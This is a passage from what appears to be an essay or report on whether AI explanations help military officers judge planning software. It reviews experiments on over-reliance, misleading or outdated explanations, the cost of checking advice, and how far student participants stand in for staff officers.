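The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Chess is also a favorable case, because both sides see the whole board and a skeptical player can test a strange move in a thousand games. Officers can test a strange plan that way only in a simulator, which may be inaccurate.

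The experiment scored AlphaZero's move as the right answer in each position, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with the machine. That makes sense when the program plays better than any human. But a commander whose planner is right 80% of the time also needs to recognize when it is wrong, and the experiment did not test that.

### When the machine is wrong

In 2024, researchers at MIT pooled 106 experiments in which people made decisions or did other tasks with the help of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not significantly change this. An earlier, smaller analysis by researchers in Germany found that people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did unaided, but no better than with an AI that gave only its answer. Most of the experiments in both analyses concerned single judgments, such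 as classifying a text, and very few involved plans.

An average of zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a question-answering experiment with 136 participants, people found explanations made by other humans, who highlighted the words that supported an answer, more helpful than explanations computed by software. But when the AI's answer was wrong, an explanation that seemed helpful could lead people to do worse, because a wrong answer is harder to reject when the case for it is better.

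The XAI program's managers reported the opposite, that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. Both can be true, because the effect depends on what the explanation shows. People will reject more bad advice if the explanation exposes the error, as the agent's reasons did in the Army's experiment with unmanned vehicles, but they will accept more of it if the explanation only presents the evidence for the advice.

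Even a true explanation can mislead people once the situation has changed. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues asked 69 people to predict the moves of an AI playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. About half used a redesigned interface that included a list of the five options the AI had rated highest for the move it had just made. More than a third of those who had the list volunteered praise for it.

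The researchers measured the error in each prediction as the gap between the AI's score for the move it made and its score for the move the participant predicted. Someone who predicted a different move that the AI rated equally highly would have an error of zero. By this measure, the two groups differed noticeably on 6 of the 17 predictions. On three, the game continued much as before, and the old list was a good guide to the next move. On the other three, the last move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list wrongly chose from it significantly more often. Scoring the predictions only as right or wrong would have shown a difference on just one of the 17.

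A military staff could make the same mistake by relying on the reasons for Monday's plan on Wednesday, after the situation has changed. The reasons were true when they were given, and officers remember them because they were clear. A planner could reduce this risk by stating which facts each reason depends on and withdrawing the explanation when one of them changes, as ROSPlan does with the facts behind a plan.

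Explanations can affect how closely people watch a machine as well as what they think of it. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) had participants supervise an autonomous robot while doing a task of their own, and measured how willing they were to leave it alone. Explaining what the robot was expected to do helped counteract people's caution towards an unfamiliar machine. This is welcome if the robot is reliable, but if it is not, people watch it less closely and might miss a failure.

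People's reports of their own reliance don't help much in finding out whether explanations affect their decisions. NIU (2023), a monograph from the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence personnel, describes an experiment in which participants said they had relied more on advice that came with a better explanation. Their actual decisions showed no such difference. A department that asks officers whether a planning system's explanations influenced them may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

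### When checking is worth the effort

People often accept a machine's advice unchecked because checking takes effort, and this can be reasonable. If one plan in ten is flawed and catching the flaw would save ten hours, a thorough check is worth one hour on average. An officer who needs two hours to check each plan does better to trust the planner. If an explanation shortens the check to ten minutes, checking every plan becomes worthwhile.

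Researchers at Stanford tested this idea with 731 people, who worked through mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, which people could solve themselves, explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. In hard mazes, where tracing a route by eye took a long time, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when an explanation let them check the AI's route quickly. Explanations that were laborious to read did not have this effect. People also over-relied on the AI less when the researchers paid them more for correct answers.

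The finding fits most of the other results. On the easy decisions in Oregon State's tank game, at least three quarters of the participants without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations were unnecessary. On the harder ones, the bars and maps were accurate but took a long time to combine, and participants could not have used them to tell that a prediction was mistaken. Corrections to a map, by contrast, are quick to apply, and the commander can see at once whether the old route is still open.

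People need help most with hard problems, but the explanations for hard problems also tend to be hard to check. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on how much easier it is to check than the problem is to solve. An officer might take an hour to work out the supply column's best route across the river, but only a minute on the radio to find out whether the bridge is down. Checking a forecast that the enemy will hold its reserve in the north may be no easier than making it, because an officer who could check the forecast would not need it.

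Under time pressure, an unreadable explanation is worse than none because it uses up minutes that the officer could have spent looking at the plan. That seems to have happened to the participants who timed out in the tank game. Explanations don't have to be short, though. People who used the after-action review took longer but did better, and they could see from its questions where to spend the time. A staff with six hours could work through a planner's reasons in that way, but a battle manager with two minutes would do better with one or two facts to confirm.

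### Students, gamers and staff officers

Most participants in these experiments were young, and many were students. Half of those who tested the after-action review were under about 24, and those who judged the rescue robot's routes were between 19 and 31. They typically used the software for one session and were paid 10 or 20 dollars, sometimes with a bonus. Online workers, who made up most of the XAI program's participants, usually have even less time and less reason to care about the result.

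Some of these findings probably apply to officers too. Anyone can have too much to read, lose track of five displays, or be swayed by a fluent argument. Military training does not remove these weaknesses, and fatigue and danger would make them worse.

Expertise matters more for the findings that depend on checking. An officer who has moved convoys through mountains would notice an impossible travel time that a student would accept, so experiments with students may underestimate how much a good explanation helps. NIU's experiment gives this view some support, because experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, perhaps because they knew what they needed to check. But experts also have firmer expectations and may reject a correct plan because it is unfamiliar, as some players in Charles River's StarCraft study rejected explanations that were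 true.

People differ in other ways apart from military experience. Barnes and colleagues repeatedly found that video game experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's own attention affected how well people worked with an agent. They concluded that training and displays should suit the individual. Two officers of the same rank could therefore benefit quite differently from the same explanation, and the results of a test on a dozen officers might mostly reflect which officers took part.

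The experiments also left out the staff that an officer works with. Participants judged the machine on their own, whereas a staff divides the work among specialists. A logistics officer can check the fuel, an engineer the bridge and an intelligence officer the forecast, so together they could catch faults that none of them would find alone. They could equally miss faults because everyone assumed that somebody else had checked. A captain who doubts the planner may also keep quiet if the colonel has already praised its plan. The battle managers in the Air Force's DASH experiments were much closer to real users than students are, but the published results cover the speed and quality of the options, not whether the software's reasons helped anyone reject a bad one.
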